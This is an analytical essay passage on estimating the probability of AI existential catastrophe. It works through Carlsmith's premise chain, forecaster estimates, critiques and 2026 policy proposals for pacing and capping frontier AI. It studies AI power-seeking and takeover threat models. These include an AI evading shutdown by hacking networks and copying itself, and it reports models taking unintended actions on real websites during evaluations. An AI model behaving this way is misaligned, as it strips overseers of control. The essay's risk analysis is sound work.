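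Motives affect how much we should learn from somebody's opinion. Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A lobbyist would call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% if it were dangerous. The lobbyist's approval should raise our estimate of the chance that it is safe from 50% to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. An independent tester might call it safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 20% if it were dangerous. This tester's approval should raise our estimate from 50% to about 82%.

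The lobbyist's opinion is nearly worthless as evidence, but it isn't evidence that the product is dangerous. If the lobbyist also gives an argument, such as the results of a safety test, other people can check the test.

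## How each doubt changes an estimate of catastrophic risk

Someone who accepts parts of the argument and doubts others can give each part a probability and multiply them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used this method to estimate the risk that AI systems take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

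The table gives a probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises, assuming the earlier premises are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
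| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he might add a percentage point or two for cases that don't quite fit the premises. He didn't put much weight on the exact figure. His low and high guesses for the premises produced estimates from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

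In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI can't fully explain this, because even if premises 1 and 2 were certain, the product of the premises' probabilities would be only 9.9%. He must also have become more pessimistic about a later premise or given more weight to scenarios the premises don't cover.

### How much evidence of capability matters

The results in mathematics, physics and medicine mostly bear on premise 1. If they raise its probability from 65% to 95%, the product rises from 5.1% to 7.5%. Companies already sell AI agents, so we might raise the probability of premise 2 to 95% as well, which gives 8.9%.

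Now suppose premise 1 has a 95% probability and a doubter changes the probability of just one later premise. The new values in the table are only examples.

| The doubter thinks that | Premise changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's other figures are right | None | 7.5% |
| The most useful AI will follow rules rather than make plans | 2, from 80% to 20% | 1.9% |
| Engineers will find it fairly easy to remove harmful aims | 3, from 40% to 10% | 1.9% |
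| People will correct dangerous systems early | 4, from 65% to 10% | 1.2% |
| Superior intelligence brings little power | 5, from 40% to 5% | 0.9% |

Any of these doubts lowers the estimate by more than the evidence of capability raised it. A person who holds one of them could therefore accept every AI breakthrough of 2026 and still reasonably end up with a lower estimate than Carlsmith's original one. Evidence of capability changes the estimate much more for people who used to doubt premise 1. Someone who had given that premise only a 5% probability, but agreed with Carlsmith about everything else, would raise their estimate from 0.4% to 7.5%.

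In May 2023 a group of superforecasters gave their own probabilities for the same premises. They were more confident than Carlsmith in the first three, at 80%, 90% and 58%, but much less confident in the last three, at 25%, 5% and 40%. Their overall estimate was 1%. They expected capable AI that would be hard to align, but mostly doubted that it would do enormous damage or take control.

### Does multiplying give too low an answer?

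The superforecasters' six figures multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. A group's combined answers don't have to multiply exactly to its overall estimate, but some people think the method itself is flawed.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each one, and so about a 2% chance overall. By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but betting markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%.

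A low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable. But if Trump won the first four stages, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so he was likely to win the last two. People find it hard to adjust for this when they have only imagined the earlier successes.

The same problem can arise with safeguards. Suppose a disaster happens only if three safeguards all fail, and each has a 40% chance of failing. Multiplying gives 6.4%. But suppose the 40% is really an average of two equally likely cases. If society is careful, each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing, and if it is careless, each has a 70% chance. The chance of disaster is then

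(0.1³ + 0.7³)/2 = 17%.

The first safeguard has a 40% chance of failing. If it fails, society is probably careless, so the second has a 62.5% chance of failing. If that fails too, the third has a 69% chance. Multiplying these gives about 17%, the correct probability that all three fail. The method works if people adjust each probability for what has already gone wrong, as Carlsmith tried to do.

People also tend to avoid very high and very low probabilities. If they give every premise 50%, an argument with six premises comes out at 1.6% and one with three at 12.5%. To check for this effect, Carlsmith compressed his argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. The two estimates differ because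 Soares thought that AI would come sooner and that people would almost certainly fail to align it in time, not because of the number of premises.

Soares also suggested breaking survival into stages. If humanity needed enough time, competent researchers and a sensible response from governments, and each had a 50% chance, its chance of survival would be only 12.5%. Carlsmith replied that humanity might not need all three, since mediocre researchers might be enough if alignment turned out to be easy. He added that some events do require several unlikely things, such as winning the lottery while being struck by lightning.

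### When a story gives too high an answer

Forecasting the outcome directly, without dividing it into stages, is also prone to error. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. Another group judged how likely they were to do so and the Soviet Union was to invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion made the break easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

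A detailed story about an AI takeover can have the same effect. Carlsmith thought his own scenario looked like "a very specific way things could go" and said such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also worried that most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already took the danger seriously.

Listing many possible disasters can mislead too. If AI could cause a catastrophe in ten independent ways, each with a 0.1% chance, the total chance is about 1%. Someone who rounds each chance up to 1%, because a lower number feels wrong, gets almost 10%.

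### More than one route to catastrophe

Carlsmith's chain covers only AI systems that seek power against people's wishes. Even for these, he called his estimate a lower bound, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. He also left out cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe several routes to catastrophe, including misuse, careless organisations and competition between developers. They reject using a single multiplication to cover them all, because each route has different requirements. Blocking one step lowers the probability of only the routes that need it.

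Suppose a takeover and gradual disempowerment each have a 5% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%.

A doubt that makes a takeover ten times less likely reduces this total only to about 5.5%, while one that makes both routes ten times less likely reduces it to 1%. The routes aren't fully independent, since both require capable AI, but accounting for this barely changes the total. If both can happen only in the 65% of cases where people can build such AI, the total is 9.6% before either doubt is applied.

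The next table shows which routes each common doubt would block if it were correct.

| Doubt | Sudden takeover by AI | Gradual disempowerment | People misusing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines won't surpass people at the work that matters | Blocked | Blocked | Less likely, but limited systems can still help people do great harm |
| AI systems won't have harmful aims | Blocked | Still open | Still open |
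| Intelligence brings little power | Less likely | Still open, because people hand power over willingly | Still open, because some people already have power |
| AI will improve slowly | Less likely | Still open, with more time to respond | Still open, with more time to respond |
| Human institutions will keep control | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked, if they can also control the people misusing it |

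Only the doubts about capability and institutions apply strongly to all three routes. Evidence from 2026 has weakened the doubt about capability, so anyone who wants to dismiss every kind of AI catastrophe now has to rely mostly on institutions. This is demanding because companies, courts and governments would have to deal with each danger and keep doing so as AI improved. Doubts about AI's aims or its route to power are good reasons to worry less about a takeover, but they give little reassurance about a dictator whose AI obeys every order.

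### Is existential risk a distraction?

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, such as spreading false information or treating people unfairly because of biased data. This argument is about priorities, so it gives no reason to change any of Carlsmith's probabilities.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the argument into claims that talk of existential risk attracts investment, gives technology executives too much influence over policy, and leads companies and politicians to concentrate on the future. It found little evidence for any of these claims. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation of the investment. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on deepfakes and fake content and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

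That is a fairly good answer to the claim that politicians ignore present harms. But work on catastrophic risk can still take people away from those harms, since a regulator with ten staff can't have all ten working full-time on both. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some choices involve a trade-off. For example, removing biased material from training data may do little to prevent a takeover. Other measures, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents, help with both.

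Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) makes a more careful case for dealing with current harms first. It accepts that superintelligent AI could be extremely dangerous, but argues that there is plenty of time because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. If true, this was a reasonable basis for waiting. But just over a year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of its AI research, so people who accept Brookings' reasoning should now think the problem is more urgent.

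Preventing a catastrophe could be a priority even if its probability is low. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project ended with a median estimate of 0.12% by 2100. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would be equivalent to about 10 million expected deaths among people alive today. Whether to spend more money on prevention also depends on how much the money would reduce the risk, and people disagree about that at least as much as they do about the probability.

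### Will there be chances to intervene?

Other critics accept that a superintelligence could be dangerous but expect people to stop it in time. Steven Pinker's advice on a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". In 2023 Blake Richards and three other researchers argued that AI would need people to supply its energy and chips until the whole economy was automated, and that people could reconsider at many points before then. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. He has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

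Swoboda and colleagues think people would have a poor chance of intervening once a superintelligence exists, because it could earn money by trading, break into computer networks, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This argument depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A machine far better than people at almost everything would, by definition, be better at avoiding shutdown, but the definition doesn't establish whether anyone will build one or how quickly it could get what it needs.

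They are more hopeful about stopping before that point. But people would have to recognise that the next system was dangerous, and then every leading developer would have to hold back. In 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments for six months, and none of the leading laboratories did.

Carlsmith sees some reason for optimism because he expects smaller failures to come before a catastrophe, and serious accidents can change what people are willing to do. Nuclear accidents led several countries to use less nuclear power, and people have so far avoided cloning humans. On a smaller scale, Anthropic cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations in October 2026 after its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. A company can make that change in a day, but giving up a profitable model would be much harder.

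The number of chances to stop a danger matters less than whether they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose people have four chances, each with a 70% probability of success. If these are independent, all four fail only 0.8% of the time. But if there is a 10% probability that nobody recognises the danger until it is too late, all four fail at least 10% of the time. Better ways of detecting the danger could therefore reduce the risk more than a fifth chance to stop it.

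### Resilience

Two people who put the risk at 1% may want very different policies because they doubt different premises. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly and stay under human control, mainly recommend resilience, which means making society better at withstanding whatever harm AI causes.

For example, they think it makes more sense to improve the filters that check incoming mail, because an AI model asked to write a persuasive email often has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud. They also oppose limiting powerful AI to a few companies, because this would concentrate power and make everyone depend on those companies' safeguards.

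Resilience is useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the pace of AI. Better computer security, for example, would protect people from criminals and make it harder for an AI system to steal money or copy itself. But a plan to recover from disasters works only if people are still able to recover, and it does little about AI systems that people trust and gradually put in charge.

### Slowing down

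*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that developers should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, so he was asking for limits on his own company as well as its rivals. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on this proposal. Companies would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and auditing, and accept independent evaluators who work inside the company. The government could block dangerous training. After producing a much stronger model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

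Amodei doesn't want a complete pause, which he thinks would be impossible to achieve and would let authoritarian states get ahead. He also objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Carlsmith's chain of premises is compatible with this objection because his estimates for the later premises include guesses about what people will do. For example, a law that made people more likely to catch dangerous systems early would lower the probability of premise 4.

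The waiting period would allow at most about four to six rounds of self-improvement a year. This would prevent the most extreme intelligence explosion, but if each round doubled AI's capability, four rounds would still make it 16 times as capable. The wait is useful only if evaluators can learn enough during it to withhold approval when necessary.

Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Karpf (2026) had earlier agreed with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race.

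This is a good reason to have people outside the industry write and enforce the rules, but a weaker objection to slowing down. A large company can afford audits more easily than a small one, but the company with the strongest model would give up the most by waiting to use it.

### Limiting how capable AI becomes

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new level of capability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

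*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reason for the limits, that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Someone who thinks aligned AI is safe would see no need for such limits. They make more sense to people who fear gradual disempowerment, since an AI can make people's judgment irrelevant without having harmful aims.

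Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, because a rule that stops a company until it has proved its safeguards work could be strict. But Altman and Brockman don't specify in their two principles how much proof is enough, and a company that judged its own proof could approve whatever it had already built.

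A limit also needs a way to measure capability. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested relying partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

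exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four possibilities. Better models have lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought limiting perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its attempts at a task. This training can make a model much better at programming or planning without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while building the kind of capable planner that Carlsmith's first premise describes.
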